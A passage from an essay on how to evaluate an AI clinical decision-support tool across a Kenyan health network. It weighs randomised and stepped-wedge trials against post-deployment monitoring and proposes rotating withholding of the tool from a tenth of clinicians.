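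Waiting can also harm patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system, so better decisions there could save many lives. If the tool prevented 3.5 failures per 1,000 visits, which is a hopeful assumption, leaving it off across the Kenyan network for a year would lead to about 1,100 avoidable failures.

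A trial need not lead to that many avoidable failures. If half of the clinicians worked without the tool for 12 weeks, their patients would have about 130 avoidable failures, on the same assumption. If the tool were harmful, those patients would have been spared the harm. Few organisations can train all their staff on one day, and randomising the order in which staff start turns the roll-out into a stepped-wedge trial at little extra cost. An organisation that gives everyone the tool at once can no longer compare staff who have it with staff who are still waiting for it.

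### What monitoring can replace

Monitoring after deployment is better than a trial at finding rare harms because it can cover every visit for years. It can show that a new version of the model fabricates more information than the last, that alerts arrive too late, or that clinicians have stopped reading them. McKinney and colleagues point out that model graders make these checks affordable on a large scale, as long as people review a sample of the grading.

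Monitoring can't show what would have happened without the tool. Suppose failures fall from 2% to 1.65% in the year after installation. The tool could have caused the drop, but so could a mild flu season or a new clinic that brought in healthier patients. Lilford and colleagues warn that small biases matter most when the expected difference is small, and here it is only 0.35 percentage points. Monitoring can also miss harm, because the failure rate can stay flat if a harmful tool is installed in a good year.

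An organisation can keep comparing outcomes with and without the tool by withholding it from a randomly chosen tenth of its clinicians for a few months at a time, in rotation. This requires about 2.8 times as many patients as an even split for the same statistical power, which matters less when visits and outcomes come from routine records. It also shows whether clinicians who have grown used to the tool do worse without it. If the tool proves beneficial, the organisation can give it to everyone and test the next version against it in the same way.
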